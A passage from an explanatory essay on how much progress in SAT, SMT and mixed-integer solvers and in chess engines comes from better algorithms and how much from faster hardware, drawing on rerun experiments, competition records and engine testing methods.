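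| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 | 72 | 187 |
| Virtual best of the old solvers | 87 | 124 | 53 | 134 |
| Virtual best of the new solvers | 124 | 198 | 124 | 198 |

The revised numbers are more reliable because they come from solvers that mostly gave right answers. The experiment still includes Jerusat, which gave one wrong answer on another machine. But most people who cite the experiment have probably seen the 2020 numbers, and comparing the two versions is also informative.

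### Dividing the credit between software and hardware

Adding up the three solvers in each group gives four totals, each out of a possible 600:

| | 2020 version | Revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old solvers, old machine | 158 | 124 |
| New solvers, old machine | 281 | 277 |
| Old solvers, new machine | 240 | 272 |
| New solvers, new machine | 573 | 559 |
| Software's share of the gain, if credited first | 30% | 35% |
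| Software's share, if credited last | 80% | 66% |
| Software's share, averaged over both orders | 55% | 51% |

In the 2020 version, the total gain is 573 − 158 = 415 problems. Software's share of it depends on whether we change the software or the machine first, and both calculations are correct. If we change the software first, the new solvers solve 123 more problems than the old ones on the Pentium, so software accounts for 30% of the gain. If we change the machine first, the old solvers solve only 82 more problems on the Xeon, so software accounts for the other 333, or 80%.

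The order matters because the two gains multiply. Suppose the old solver on the old machine would need 900,000 seconds for a problem, the new machine is 20 times faster and the new solver is 100 times faster. The new machine alone cuts the time to 45,000 seconds and the new solver alone cuts it to 9,000, both over the 900-second limit. Together they cut it to 450 seconds, so whichever change comes last gets all the credit for solving the problem. If a problem takes 5,000 seconds at first, either change is enough to solve it, so the one that comes first gets the credit.

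In the 2020 totals, changing only the solvers adds 123 solved problems, and changing only the machine adds 82. Changing both adds 415, so 210 of the added problems, just over half, appear only when both change.

The limit of 200 problems hides some of this effect. In the revision, the new solvers on the Xeon solve 188, 184 and 187 problems, which leaves little room for improvement. If the set had included more hard problems, the new solvers on the new machine would probably have pulled further ahead, and software's share would have fallen below 35% when credited first and risen above 66% when credited last. Close to the limit, the order hardly matters. The virtual best solver, which counts a problem as solved if any solver in the group solves it, reaches 198 of 200 for the new solvers on the Xeon, and software's share is then 49% when credited first and 44% when credited last.

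Averaging over the two orders is the Shapley value again, this time with software and hardware as the two players. It looks like a neat way out, but it adds less than it seems to. If a is the total for old solvers on the old machine, s for new solvers on the old machine, h for old solvers on the new machine and b for new solvers on the new machine, software's averaged share is

$$\frac{(s-a)+(b-h)}{2(b-a)} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s-h}{2(b-a)}$$

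So the average is close to a half whenever the two crossed totals, s and h, are close to each other, however large b is. In the revision they are 277 and 272, so the average is 51%. The range from 35% to 66% is more informative, because its width shows how much of the gain comes from neither software nor hardware alone.

### Solvers that hardly benefit from a faster machine

Grasp's results are the strangest in the 2020 version. It solved 73 formulas on the old computer and only 76 on one twenty years newer. It also beat zChaff on both machines, though Chaff was far ahead of Grasp in the Museum's reruns. The parser bug probably explains both results. A solver that misreads a formula may quickly answer the wrong problem, and it will do so about as often on a slow machine as on a fast one. Nobody checked the answers, so these would have counted as solved.

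But there is a real effect of the same kind, and solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth show it best. Knuth wrote several for *The Art of Computer Programming*, each representing a different period, all in the same style and without special tricks for particular hardware. Differences between them therefore come mostly from the algorithm and not from the quality of the programming. In the revision, they solved:

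| Knuth's solver | Pentium | Xeon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backtracking | 6 | 6 |
| Backtracking with look-ahead | 16 | 19 |
| Clause learning | 30 | 98 |
| Clause learning with preprocessing | 36 | 111 |

Look-ahead means testing the consequences of several choices before committing to one. The faster machine leaves the count unchanged for plain backtracking and more than triples it for clause learning.

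The order of the changes matters most in this comparison. Going from backtracking on the Pentium to clause learning on the Xeon solves 92 more problems. Changing the machine first adds none of them, while changing it last adds 68. This is probably because backtracking's running time grows very quickly with the size of the formula. If the time doubles with each extra variable, a machine that is 20 times faster can handle only about four more variables. Clause learning's running time grows more slowly on many structured problems, so the same speed-up brings many more of them within the time limit.

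The 2020 version seemed to contain a counterexample. Knuth's backtracking solver with preprocessing solved 45 problems on the Xeon, more than his clause-learning solver did on the Pentium, which the paper called remarkable. In the revision, the backtracking solver's count is 12 on both machines. The revision doesn't explain the drop, but wrong answers are the likely cause.

### MapleSat19 and the modern cache

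In 2020, MapleSat19 solved the most problems of any solver on the Xeon (195) but the fewest of the new solvers on the Pentium (77, against 106 for Glucose). It was also weak on the Pentium in the revision, with 72 against 105. Fichte's team found this surprising and had no good explanation. They suspected that MapleSat19 was running out of memory, because it keeps a record of learned clauses even after deleting them, but saw no sign of this on their problems.

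They also suspect that developers have tuned the newest solvers to modern hardware. A SAT solver spends much of its time fetching clauses from memory, and modern processors have large caches, which are fast memory next to the processor. A modern processor can also carry out many more instructions in the time that one fetch from main memory takes, so extra computation such as inprocessing takes relatively less time than it used to. A solver that relies on these features loses their benefit on a Pentium III. Lingeling fits this pattern. In the revision, its 2013 version solved 85 problems on the Pentium and its 2019 version solved 67, while on the Xeon they solved 186 and 178.

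If this is right, some of the progress in software consists of adapting to new hardware, and that part can't show up on an old machine. Siege, one of the old solvers, already arranged its data with the cache in mind, and its count of solved instances more than doubled on the Xeon, from 43 to 96, while Jerusat's rose from 38 to 71. CaDiCaL, which also uses inprocessing, did fine on the Pentium, so not all new solvers are tuned to modern machines.

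### Problems, machines and lost source code

The 200 problems come from the competitions of 2009 and 2012. The researchers who assembled the set sorted the candidates by difficulty, then sampled them along a bell curve. Fichte's team tried several sets with Glucose, one of the solvers being compared, and chose this one because it was hard enough to separate good solvers but not too hard for old ones. Developers have often tuned solvers on this set, which may have helped the new ones, but Forklift, siege and Jerusat predate these problems.

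The age of the set also limits what it can show about recent progress. MiniSat's 2008 version, which was in neither group, solved 83 problems on the Pentium, 40 more than the best solver from 2003. Glucose's 2016 version solved only 22 more than MiniSat. But MiniSat solved 173 of the 200 problems on a modern machine, leaving little room for newer solvers to do better. In the Museum's reruns, later solvers kept pulling ahead of MiniSat, so the smaller gain on this set does not mean that progress slowed sharply after 2008.

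Other choices put the newer hardware at a disadvantage. The authors rejected recent competition problems partly because many were too large for the Pentium. The 512-megabyte limit left almost all of the Xeon machine's 128 gigabytes of memory unused, and they left out parallel solvers. Raising the limit to 1 gigabyte made hardly any difference, but that check used problems small enough for the old machine. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a faster processor with a bigger cache, but not the effect of more memory and more cores, which matter a great deal to someone with a huge formula.

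However, the hardware had more time to improve, since the two machines are 20 years apart and the solvers in the revision are only 13 to 16 years apart. The older machine, a 467 MHz Pentium III, was already out of date by 2003. The team also had a Pentium 4 from 2002, but they wanted the oldest machine that could still do the job. A Pentium II was too old because modern operating systems and solvers together need at least a gigabyte of memory, and the Pentium II could use only half of that.

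The old group was also limited to solvers that survived. Siege's author had retired and the source code seems to be lost, so only compiled programs remain. A backup of old experiments contained a compiled copy of BerkMin, another strong solver, but it depended on a system library so old that the team couldn't get it to run on modern Linux. BerkMin's developers didn't reply to a request for the code. For the revision, the team also searched SAT Heritage, an archive of historic solvers that Laurent Simon and two colleagues had launched in summer 2020, and found working copies of both BerkMin and its successor Forklift. Forklift solved 105 problems on the Xeon, which put it level with the best new solver. In 2020 the best old solver had been 13 problems behind. Recovering one program was enough to close that gap, so small differences between the groups shouldn't be given much weight.

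### "At least as much impact" or "no clear winner"

Fichte's team wrote in the abstract of both versions that progress in algorithms has had "at least as much impact" as progress in hardware. In their conclusion they reported "no clear winner", with a slight advantage for new solvers on the old machine.

The 2020 numbers fit the abstract reasonably well. The new solvers on the Pentium had the better best result (106 to 93), worst result (77 to 71) and average (94 to 80), and they tied on the virtual best. The revised numbers fit the abstract less well. The best results tie at 105, the worst are 72 and 71, and the averages are about 92 and 91. On the virtual best, the old solvers on the Xeon win by 134 to 124. The revision still says that the new solvers "clearly" win the individual comparisons, but this no longer matches its table. Pairing every new solver with every old one gives five wins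 for the new, three for the old and one tie. (The revision gives the score as 4 to 3 because it omits MapleSat19's win over Jerusat by one problem.) "About as much" is a fair summary, and the paper's conclusion is closer to it than the abstract is.

Some later claims are stronger. In *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (2023), an article for a general computing audience, Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues cited the experiment and wrote that algorithmic progress "dominates" in SAT solving. The totals for old solvers on the new computer and new solvers on the old one don't support that. One could defend the claim with Knuth's solvers, since the Xeon achieved next to nothing without clause learning, but most of what clause learning achieved on the Xeon likewise depended on having the Xeon. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which uses the result as background for a study of AI training,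 more carefully calls the algorithmic improvements "just as impactful" as the hardware.

### The same question in mixed-integer programming

A linear programming solver finds the best solution that satisfies a list of linear constraints, such as how much of each product a factory should make. Mixed-integer programming is much harder because some of the variables, such as the number of trucks to send, must be whole numbers. Robert Bixby studied linear programming solvers up to 2001 and credited faster machines and better algorithms with a speedup of about a thousand times each, so that a model that once took a year took under 30 seconds.

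The most thorough recent study is by Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. They could not run the new programs on the old 32-bit computer, because those programs need 64-bit processors, so they measured the hardware and software improvements separately. For hardware, they timed a routine in the commercial solver CPLEX that had apparently not changed between versions, since the versions took exactly the same number of steps on each problem. According to the slides from a talk on the study, the routine's average time on 16 problems fell from 1,146 seconds on an 870 MHz Pentium III to 56 seconds on a modern Intel i7, a speedup of about 20 times. When the other cores of the i7 were busy, the speedup was only about half as large.

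The software test compared solvers from around 2001 with those from 2020, all on the i7, using the fastest solver from each period on each problem. On problems that both could solve within 24 hours, the new solvers were about 9 times faster at linear programming and about 50 times faster at mixed-integer programming. Multiplying by the hardware factor gives total speed-ups of about 180 and 1,000.

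Speed-ups are easier to divide between hardware and software than counts, because their logarithms add up. Software's share is log 50 / log 1,000, or 57%, for mixed-integer programming and 42% for linear programming. These shares still depend on whether hardware or software is changed first. Koch's team measured the hardware factor on old code and the software factor on the new machine, which amounts to changing the hardware first. In the SAT experiment, that order gave software its larger share. The team's software factor also includes some hardware improvement, because the new solvers could use eight cores and the team kept whichever result was faster.

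The factor of 50 leaves out the many problems that only the new solvers could solve. In a 2017 benchmark set of 240 problems, no old solver could solve 149 of them within a day on the modern machine, while the new solvers took 104 seconds on average (a geometric mean). Koch's team show that if each failure is treated as taking exactly the time limit, the speed-up is 37 with a limit of one hour and 335 with a limit of 24 hours. If each failure counts as ten times the 24-hour limit, it is 1,647. The solvers are the same in each case, so a researcher can get almost any number by choosing the limit and the penalty. Koch's team recommend separately reporting the speed-up on problems that both old and new solvers can solve and the number of newly solvable problems. This would suit SAT too.

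Faster machines alone would not have closed the gap. Only 14 problems took the old solvers between two and 24 hours, so giving them twelve times as long added very few solutions. The result for Knuth's backtracking solver was similar but more extreme. The paper acknowledges two biases. Developers had tuned the new solvers on these benchmark collections, which exaggerates progress, but people also tend to avoid writing models that current solvers can't handle, so collections from any period underrepresent such models.

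### Has anyone repeated the SAT experiment?

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest thing to a repeat is the 2021 revision, by the same authors with the same problems and the same two machines. They also tried a Sun computer from about 2000, where solvers usually solved a few more problems than on the Pentium, and AMD processors from 2020, where they solved a few fewer than on the Xeon. The outcome therefore doesn't seem to depend on one unusual machine.

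Fichte's team wrote that they did not plan another round soon. They thought an open call for entries would encourage developers to optimise modern solvers for old hardware, which would distort the comparison. That worry is reasonable if the aim is to compare solvers as people used them. Testing a new solver rewritten for a Pentium III would also be useful, because it would show how much of the software gain comes from ideas that would have worked in 1999.

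The paper said that a rerun would be interesting once Armin Biere had finished repairing the early solvers. Biere and colleagues have since published those repairs with the SAT Museum, including a fix for zChaff, whose errors came from code that did not work properly on 64-bit machines. A new experiment could therefore put Grasp and zChaff back in the old group, and use problems hard enough that the new solvers don't solve them all.

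## SMT solvers: reruns of past winners and twenty years of competition records

Most SMT solvers contain a SAT solver, so they gain from improvements in SAT solving. They also contain theory solvers, which reason about numbers, arrays or fixed-width words, and these have improved separately. SMT-COMP, the field's annual competition, began in 2005, and 35 different solvers had entered it by 2010. *6 Years of SMT-COMP* (Barrett, Deters and colleagues) reports that 14 of the 35 used the same SAT engine, MiniSat, so much of the difference between those 14 must have come from their other parts.

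### How an SMT solver works

Suppose x and y are integers, at least one of them is 5 or more, neither is negative, and x + y ≤ 4. There is no solution, and most SMT solvers would find this out by the lazy approach. The solver replaces each inequality with a letter: A for x ≥ 5, B for y ≥ 5, C for x + y ≤ 4, D for x ≥ 0 and E for y ≥ 0. The SAT solver works only with the clauses (A or B), C, D and E. It must make C, D and E true, and might then try A true and B false.

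The arithmetic solver now checks whether any numbers fit this choice. None do, because x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 0 make x + y at least 5. It returns a new clause, (not A or not C or not E), which rules out these three inequalities holding together. That forces A to be false and therefore B to be true. But y ≥ 5 and x ≥ 0 conflict with C in the same way, so the arithmetic solver returns (not B or not C or not D). No assignment satisfies all the clauses, so the answer is "unsatisfiable". The new clauses work like those a SAT solver learns from its own conflicts.

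The Barcelogic team introduced a refinement called theory propagation, in which the arithmetic solver can draw conclusions before the SAT solver guesses. From x + y ≤ 4 and y ≥ 0, it works out that x is at most 4, so A must be false. B must be false by the same reasoning, so the clause (A or B) fails without any guesses.

Many formulas mix theories. *The SMT Competition 2015–2018* (Weber, Conchon and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that neither an arithmetic solver nor a solver for functions could prove contradictory alone. It has integers x and y, an unknown function f and an unknown property P. The formula requires that x ≤ y, that y ≤ x, and that f(x) − f(y) has the property P but 0 does not. The arithmetic solver derives x = y and passes this to the solver for functions, which derives f(x) = f(y) and passes that back. The arithmetic solver then derives f(x) − f(y) = 0, so P would have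 to be both true and false of 0.

The eager approach translates the whole problem into a SAT formula at the start. If x and y in the first example are 4-bit words instead of integers, each becomes four true/false variables, and the addition becomes clauses that describe an adder circuit. An ordinary SAT solver then solves the formula. The answer also changes, because x = 5 and y = 15 is now a solution. Their sum, 20, doesn't fit in four bits and wraps round to 4. Real processors overflow like this, so people who check software want fixed-width words. The large majority of SMT-COMP entrants used the eager approach for fixed-width words, and most used the lazy approach elsewhere.

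### The winners of 2005 to 2010 on the same problems

Barrett and colleagues, who organised the competition in those years, took the winners in linear arithmetic over the real numbers and ran them all on one cluster. They used 202 problems from the 2009 competition and gave each solver 30 minutes per problem.

| Winner | Solved (of 202) | Total time on solved problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplics (2005) | 166 | 10,121 s |
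| Yices 1.0 (2006) | 183 | 2,555 s |
| Yices 1.0.10 (2007) | 183 | 2,590 s |
| Yices 2, first prototype (2008) | 186 | 4,587 s |
| Yices 2, second prototype (2009) | 185 | 3,311 s |
| MathSAT 5 (2010) | 185 | 4,568 s |

Simplics also wrongly reported two unsatisfiable formulas as satisfiable, an error that a later release fixed. The number of solved problems rises by 17 in 2006 and then hardly changes. The total times are harder to interpret, because a solver that solves three extra problems just before the time limit can add well over an hour to its total.

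Some later progress doesn't show up in the number of problems solved. The 2009 winner solved one problem fewer than the 2008 winner, but it immediately answered many moderately easy problems that took the older version some time. It was also more than ten times faster than Simplics on many problems. A program verifier may send a solver thousands of easy questions, so this speedup can matter more to its users than solving one more hard problem.

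The comparison is probably a little unfair to Simplics. The public library held 174 problems of this kind when Simplics competed, 501 a year later and 543 in 2009, so most of the test problems were probably unavailable to its developers but available to those of its successors. Still, the main change in the 2006 jump from Simplics to Yices 1.0 was a better algorithm, and Bruno Dutertre and Leonardo de Moura of SRI International submitted both solvers.

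### One idea, one theory

According to Barrett's team, progress in other theories usually followed the same pattern. One solver introduced a key idea and pulled ahead in one division of the competition, and most rivals adopted the idea within a few years. After that, the division saw only minor improvements while the field's attention moved to another theory. The team names four such jumps.

The 2006 jump in real arithmetic came from a new version of the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints. An SMT solver's arithmetic part constantly has to add and withdraw constraints as the SAT solver makes and undoes choices. In the example above, the new method would define s = x + y once. After that, x ≥ 5 and s ≤ 4 are bounds on single variables, so the solver can withdraw x ≥ 5 by dropping a bound and keep the rest of its work.

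The 2007 jump was in problems with quantifiers, which are statements like "for every n, f(n) is greater than n". A solver can't try every n, so it looks through the formula for terms that fit the pattern f(n). If the formula mentions f(7), the solver adds the instance f(7) > 7. The search for such terms, called E-matching, must also account for all known equalities, and it can take most of the running time. Z3, a new solver from Microsoft Research, did this search much more efficiently.

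In 2008 Boolector, by Robert Brummayer and Armin Biere, introduced several new ideas for solving formulas over fixed-width words. Solvers in this division also relied heavily on rewriting, which simplifies the formula before the solver translates it into SAT. For example, a solver that replaces x − x with 0 doesn't have to build a circuit for the subtraction.

The 2010 jump came from MathSAT 5, which introduced techniques made specifically for integers. The equation 2x − 2y = 1, for example, has infinitely many real solutions, so a solver that finds x = 0.5 and y = 0 can split the problem into x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1, find another fractional solution in each half, and go on splitting forever. A divisibility check shows immediately that the equation has no integer solutions, because the left side is even for all integers x and y.

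None of the four changed what counts as a correct answer. However, the evidence for the flattening after each jump is weaker than the evidence for the jumps. Barrett's team reran all six winners only for real arithmetic. For the other theories, they compare one year's entrants with the previous winner, and by 2010 only two solvers entered the integer division. The team had also written several of the solvers (de Moura worked on Yices, Z3 and Simplics), so they knew the field well but were not neutral.

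### When the strongest solver doesn't enter

Later competition records are harder to interpret because the set of entrants kept changing. *The 2012 SMT Competition* (Cok, Griggio and colleagues, 2012) reports that the organisers ran the previous year's winners beside the new entrants. In the four divisions with enough entrants to count, the new winner beat the old one in two, beat one of two joint winners in the third, and lost in the fourth. In eight further demonstration divisions, the 2011 version of Z3 beat all the new entrants. Z3 had not entered in 2012, and the teams that did enter had not necessarily prepared for these eight divisions, so we can infer little from these results about whether SMT solving had stalled.

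In 2013 the SMT community skipped its competition and reran solvers from recent years instead. *SMT-EVAL 2013 data release* (Stump, 2013) reports 1,663,478 runs, covering 45 solver versions and every problem in the library, with 25 minutes allowed per problem. The evaluation went back only to 2010 because that year the competition switched to version 2 of the SMT-LIB language, which solvers written for version 1 could not read.

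*SMT-EVAL 2013* (Weber, Cok and Stump, 2013) presents results from the first quarter of the problems. The share of runs that finished in under a second rose from 70% for the 2010 solvers to 84% for the 2013 solvers. Coverage had much less room to grow, since at least one 2010 solver could already solve 97.4% of the problems. The figures for the next three years were 99.3%, 98.6% and 99.1%.

The dip in 2012 was again due to which solvers entered. The clearest case is a set of 449 problems that combine quantifiers with multiplication of integer variables. The field solved 66% of them in 2010, 97% in 2011, 75% in 2012 and 97% in 2013. Only two families of solvers, CVC3 and Z3, could handle such problems, and Z3 entered only in 2011 and 2013. The real progress was CVC3's rise from 66% in 2010 to 75% in 2012, which is easy to miss in the yearly totals.

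Newer versions also failed on some problems that older versions had solved. The 2011 version of Z3 solved 15 problems that no other solver in the evaluation did, including the 2013 version of Z3. The 2013 version was the only one to solve 21 other problems. In all, 15 of the 45 solver versions solved at least one problem that no other version did.

Cok, Stump and Weber (2015) concluded in *The 2013 Evaluation of SMT-COMP and SMT-LIB* that competition results were "quite sensitive to randomness". Until then the organisers had drawn a random sample of problems each year. From 2015 to 2018 they ran every solver on every eligible problem, which took 7.6 years of computing time in 2018 alone.

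The report on those four competitions measures progress with a virtual best solver for each year. On the problems that consecutive competitions had in common, the number solved rose by 0.1% in 2015, fell by 3.5% in 2016, rose by 3.9% in 2017 and rose by 0.3% in 2018. Z3 accounts for most of the fall and recovery. In 2015 one version of Z3 solved more than 5,600 floating-point problems that no other solver could, and in 2016 it was absent from that division.

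One fall was a real regression, in a separate track that tests solvers on long series of related questions like those a program verifier generates. The problems common to all four years contain about 30.4 million questions. The virtual best solver answered 99.95% of them in 2015 and 185,625 fewer in 2016. Weber and colleagues attribute the entire loss to Z3 slowing down on two files. In 2018 the total was still 1,611 below 2015's.

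So few questions were left unanswered that these totals could show little progress. The organisers responded in 2019 by dropping problems that every entrant had solved in under a second the year before. They also added a score for answers within 24 seconds, a limit inspired by a use of SMT solvers at Amazon. Applying that limit to the old results changes the winner in many divisions.

### The same problem over fifteen years

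Progress on single problems is uneven. SMT-LIB has a page for each problem that lists every solver's times in past competitions. These are Boolector's times, in seconds, on two satisfiable problems about fixed-width words. The first three rows all come from the 2013 evaluation.

| Boolector version | First problem | Second problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 388 | 7.8 |
| 2012 | 178 | 0.3 |
| 2013 | 67 | 4.6 |
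| 2014 | | 6.4 |
| 2015 | 150 | 1.9 |
| 2016 | 153 | 4.4 |
| 2017 | 158 | 1.0 |
| 2018 | 118 | 110 |
| 2019 | | 0.8 |

Boolector became almost six times faster on the first problem from 2011 to 2013, but on the second problem the 2012 version was fourteen times faster than the 2013 one. Later versions never got back to 67 seconds on the first problem, and on the second the 2018 version took about a hundred times as long as the versions before and after it.

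Hardware can't explain this, because the competition used the same type of machine from 2013 to 2023. Another solver, Yices 2, took 0.12 to 0.13 seconds on the second problem every year from 2014 to 2019. Part of the explanation may be that the organisers rename the variables and reorder the formula each year so that solvers can't recognise a problem. These changes can greatly affect running times. Running times on satisfiable problems also depend more on luck, because the search ends as soon as it finds a solution.

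Z3 did no better on the first problem. Its 2013 version took 36 seconds, and the versions entered between 2016 and 2022 took between 51 and 104. The best time by any solver on this type of machine fell from Z3's 36 seconds in 2013 to 18 seconds in 2022, set by a solver called STP. Averaging over thousands of problems partly cancels these ups and downs and makes the trend visible. But an upgrade can easily make a solver worse on the particular problem a user depends on.

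Software verification tools turn claims about a program into thousands of SMT problems, and the proof goes through only if the solver answers all of them in time. In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) took such problems from existing verification projects, made changes that don't affect their meaning, such as renaming and reordering, and tried them on successive versions of Z3. Newer versions tended to be less stable on these projects than older ones. Developers had adjusted their proofs until the version of Z3 they were using accepted them, which gave the old version an advantage, the reverse of the bias in the competition reruns.

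### What a database of every competition can show

Schurr and colleagues assembled competition records into a database that covers 82 solvers in 484 variants. The results from 2007 to 2012 had gone offline in a server migration, and the team recovered them from a backup.

Competition results can't be used to rank SMT solvers from different years, because the machines and the problems kept changing. The competition has used six generations of hardware, and the number of problems grew from 355 in 2005 to 129,361 in 2025. The reruns of 2010 and 2013 avoid this by using one type of machine. But neither was a time-leap experiment like the one for SAT, so they measure only the progress in software, not hardware's share.

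Schurr's team asked a different question, which is how similar two solvers are. They treat a solver's running times on n problems as a list of n numbers, or a vector, and compute the cosine distance between two such vectors:

$$d(x, y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

If a solver takes 10 and 100 seconds on two problems, and 5 and 50 on a machine twice as fast, the two vectors of times point in the same direction and the distance between them is 0. A solver that takes 100 seconds on the first problem and 10 on the second is at a distance of about 0.8 from both of those runs. The measure therefore ignores overall speed and depends on which problems take a solver relatively long. A standard algorithm then places the solvers on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together and a line tracing each solver through the years.

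The independence from hardware is only approximate. An unsolved problem counts as 40 minutes on any machine, so halving all the other times slightly changes the vector's direction. These large entries also dominate the sums, so the map mostly reflects which problems a solver fails to solve or solves very slowly.

In floating-point arithmetic, the solvers that translate everything into fixed-width words lie close together on the map, while solvers that use other methods are scattered further away. A combined solver that runs programs of both kinds lies in between. On the map for quantified formulas with unknown functions, however, the solvers cluster, and newer versions lie close to older ones. Either they have come to use similar techniques or the problems are too easy to tell them apart. No direction on either map means "better", so a long trail shows that a solver changed but not whether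 it improved. Schurr's team call their reading of the maps preliminary.

Bitwuzla, a successor to Boolector, made one of the longest jumps on the floating-point map. The team attributes the jump to a new abstraction-refinement method for fixed-width words, which also helped with floating-point problems. They don't say how many more problems it solved.

Solvers can use abstraction to put off translating operations that need large circuits until it is necessary. To multiply two double-precision numbers, a solver has to multiply two 53-bit words, which takes 53 × 53 = 2,809 one-bit products and the circuits to add them up. With abstraction, the solver instead replaces the product of x and y with a new variable p and adds only a few simple facts, such as "if x is 0 then p is 0". If this weaker problem has no solution, neither does the original, and the solver doesn't need to build the circuit.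 If the SAT solver finds a solution, the SMT solver checks it. A solution with x = 3, y = 5 and p = 7 is wrong, so the SMT solver adds a fact that rules it out and tries again. It builds the full circuit only if the simple facts are not enough.

STP already used abstraction and refinement for reading from arrays when it entered the competition in 2006. As with several of the earlier jumps, the gain came from adapting a general method to one theory.

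### Wrong answers and a changing standard

All of these comparisons assume that the solvers' answers are right, and SMT solvers have a worse record of correctness than SAT solvers. They are also much larger programs, typically 40,000 to 60,000 lines of code according to Barrett's team, and CVC3 had over 130,000. In 2009 Brummayer and Biere tested well-known SMT solvers on randomly generated formulas about fixed-width words, and six of the solvers gave wrong answers.

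The organisers have changed the penalties for wrong answers several times. In 2005 a correct answer earned one point, a false "unsatisfiable" lost eight and a false "satisfiable" lost four. From 2006 every wrong answer lost eight points, and a solver with more than three in one division was disqualified from the whole competition. The organisers dropped that rule in 2009, after it had disqualified a new solver whose developers had misunderstood what "satisfiable" meant for formulas with quantifiers. By 2012 they considered the technology mature enough that a single wrong answer should bar a solver from winning.

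Often nobody knows the right answer independently of the solvers. Since 2017 the competition has included problems with no recorded answer, and it accepts the solvers' answers unless two otherwise reliable solvers disagree. There were 79 such disagreements in 2016, one in 2017 and none in 2018, and in every case the developers found and fixed a bug. The decline is encouraging, but two solvers that share an error can agree on a wrong answer. Schurr's database likewise infers an answer when two different solvers gave it in the same competition and no third solver contradicted them. Proof certificates would be a firmer basis because they let a small separate program check an "unsatisfiable" answer.

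The SMT-LIB standard has also changed. The organisers left 11,966 problems out of the 2015 and 2016 competitions while the community debated operations with incompletely defined results, mainly division on fixed-width words. The move from version 1 to version 2 changed the notation far more than the meaning, but it did more damage to the historical record. Six of the twelve solvers from 2009 never competed again, and Cok and colleagues think the new format was the reason. Because the 2013 evaluation started at version 2, it left out the years in which Barrett's team had found three of their four big jumps. The planned version 3 could cause similar gaps, because old, unmaintained solvers may need a translator to run on new problems.

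## Chess engines: how much extra computing time an old version needs

A SAT or SMT solver either finishes a problem or fails, but a chess engine can give a move whenever it is stopped, and its moves tend to improve the longer it searches. Experimenters can therefore give an old engine more and more time until it scores half the points against a new one. The factor by which they had to increase its time is the compute-equivalent gain. Most of these experiments use Stockfish, a free engine that has been at or near the top for more than a decade and whose old versions still run.

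### How an engine searches

Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The engine evaluates the nine positions that can result, in pawns, from White's point of view:

| White's move | Value after each of Black's replies |
| --- | --- |
| A | 3, 5, 4 |
| B | 2, 8, 9 |
| C | 6, 1, 7 |

Black will choose the lowest number in each row, so A is worth 3, B is worth 2 and C is worth 1. White should play A.

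Alpha-beta search finds the same move by evaluating six positions instead of nine. The engine evaluates all three replies to A, which shows that White can get 3. The first reply to B gives 2, so Black can hold White to 2 or less after B. That is worse than A, and the engine skips the other two replies. The first reply to C gives 6, so C could still be better than A. The second gives 1, which makes C worse than A, and the engine skips the third.

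The saving depends on the order in which the engine looks at the moves. If it looks at C, then B, then A, each move turns out better than the last, and it has to evaluate all nine positions. If it starts with A and always looks at Black's strongest reply first, it needs to evaluate only five. In a deep tree with perfect ordering, the engine has to examine only one good reply at every second half-move, so with each half-move the number of positions grows by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of legal moves. With 35 legal moves that factor is about 6, which is why Regan estimates sixfold growth per half-move.

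Engines therefore try to search the best moves first. They search one half-move deep, then two, then three, and use the results of each search to order the moves in the next. They try a move early if it refuted the opponent's last move in a neighbouring position. They also keep a table of positions they have already searched, because different sequences of moves often lead to the same position.

The techniques above don't change which move the engine finds, but modern engines also use some that can. They search moves late in the ordering less deeply (late move reductions), then search again, more deeply, any that score unexpectedly well. With null-move pruning, an engine lets one side pass. If that side is still so far ahead that the opponent would have avoided the position, the engine stops searching there. This goes wrong when having to move is a disadvantage, which happens mostly in endgames.

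If the replies to C in the example led to 6, 8 and 7, C would be the best move, worth 6. But if C sacrifices a knight, a quick evaluation right after the move shows White behind by the equivalent of three pawns. An engine that relies on this evaluation rejects C and plays A.

Stockfish prunes very heavily, discarding over 90% of moves according to its developers' FAQ. *Useful data*, a collection of the developers' measurements, reports that Stockfish 10 searched 120.6 billion positions to reach a depth of 49 from the starting position, while Stockfish 17 searched 357 million, 338 times fewer. The branching factor, which the developers define as the number of positions searched raised to the power of 1/depth, only fell from 1.68 to 1.49. The 338-fold reduction overstates the improvement, because a search to depth 49 covers less when the engine prunes more. Only games can show whether the extra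 depth makes up for what the engine overlooks.

### How developers decide that a change helps

Most changes to a strong engine add a few Elo points at best, too few for a short match to detect. If half the games are draws, the Elo difference estimated from a 100-game match has a standard error of about 25 points.

Stockfish's developers test changes with Fishtest, a system that plays games on volunteers' computers. According to *Creating my first test*, a Stockfish guide for contributors, the changed version first plays the current one with 10 seconds per player for the whole game, plus 0.1 seconds per move. If it passes, it plays again with 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move. The games come in pairs with the same opening and the colours swapped, so that an opening that favours one colour gives neither version an advantage.

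Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test, so the number of games isn't fixed in advance. The developers choose two hypotheses, such as "this change loses 1.75 points" and "this change gains 0.25 points", on an Elo scale that adjusts for the number of draws. As results come in, Fishtest divides their probability under one hypothesis by their probability under the other and takes the logarithm. It stops when the logarithm reaches 2.94 or −2.94, which means the results are about 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

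The guide's example is a change that removed a rule from the code, so the test only had to show that the engine got no worse. The new version won 10,234 of the short games, lost 10,021 and drew 17,753, a lead of about 2 Elo. The change passed after these 38,008 games and again after 91,232 longer ones. Bigger gains take less time to confirm. In an example from *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide by another engine developer, a change worth about 14 Elo passed after 4,186 games.

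Nontrivial changes that only make the program run faster go through the same kind of test. The developers estimate that running 1% faster is worth about 2.1 Elo in the short games and 1.4 in the longer ones, so they can compare the gain from a better search with the gain from a faster one. But almost all of this testing uses very fast games on a single processor core, which is quite different from analysing a position overnight.

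### What the rating lists mix together

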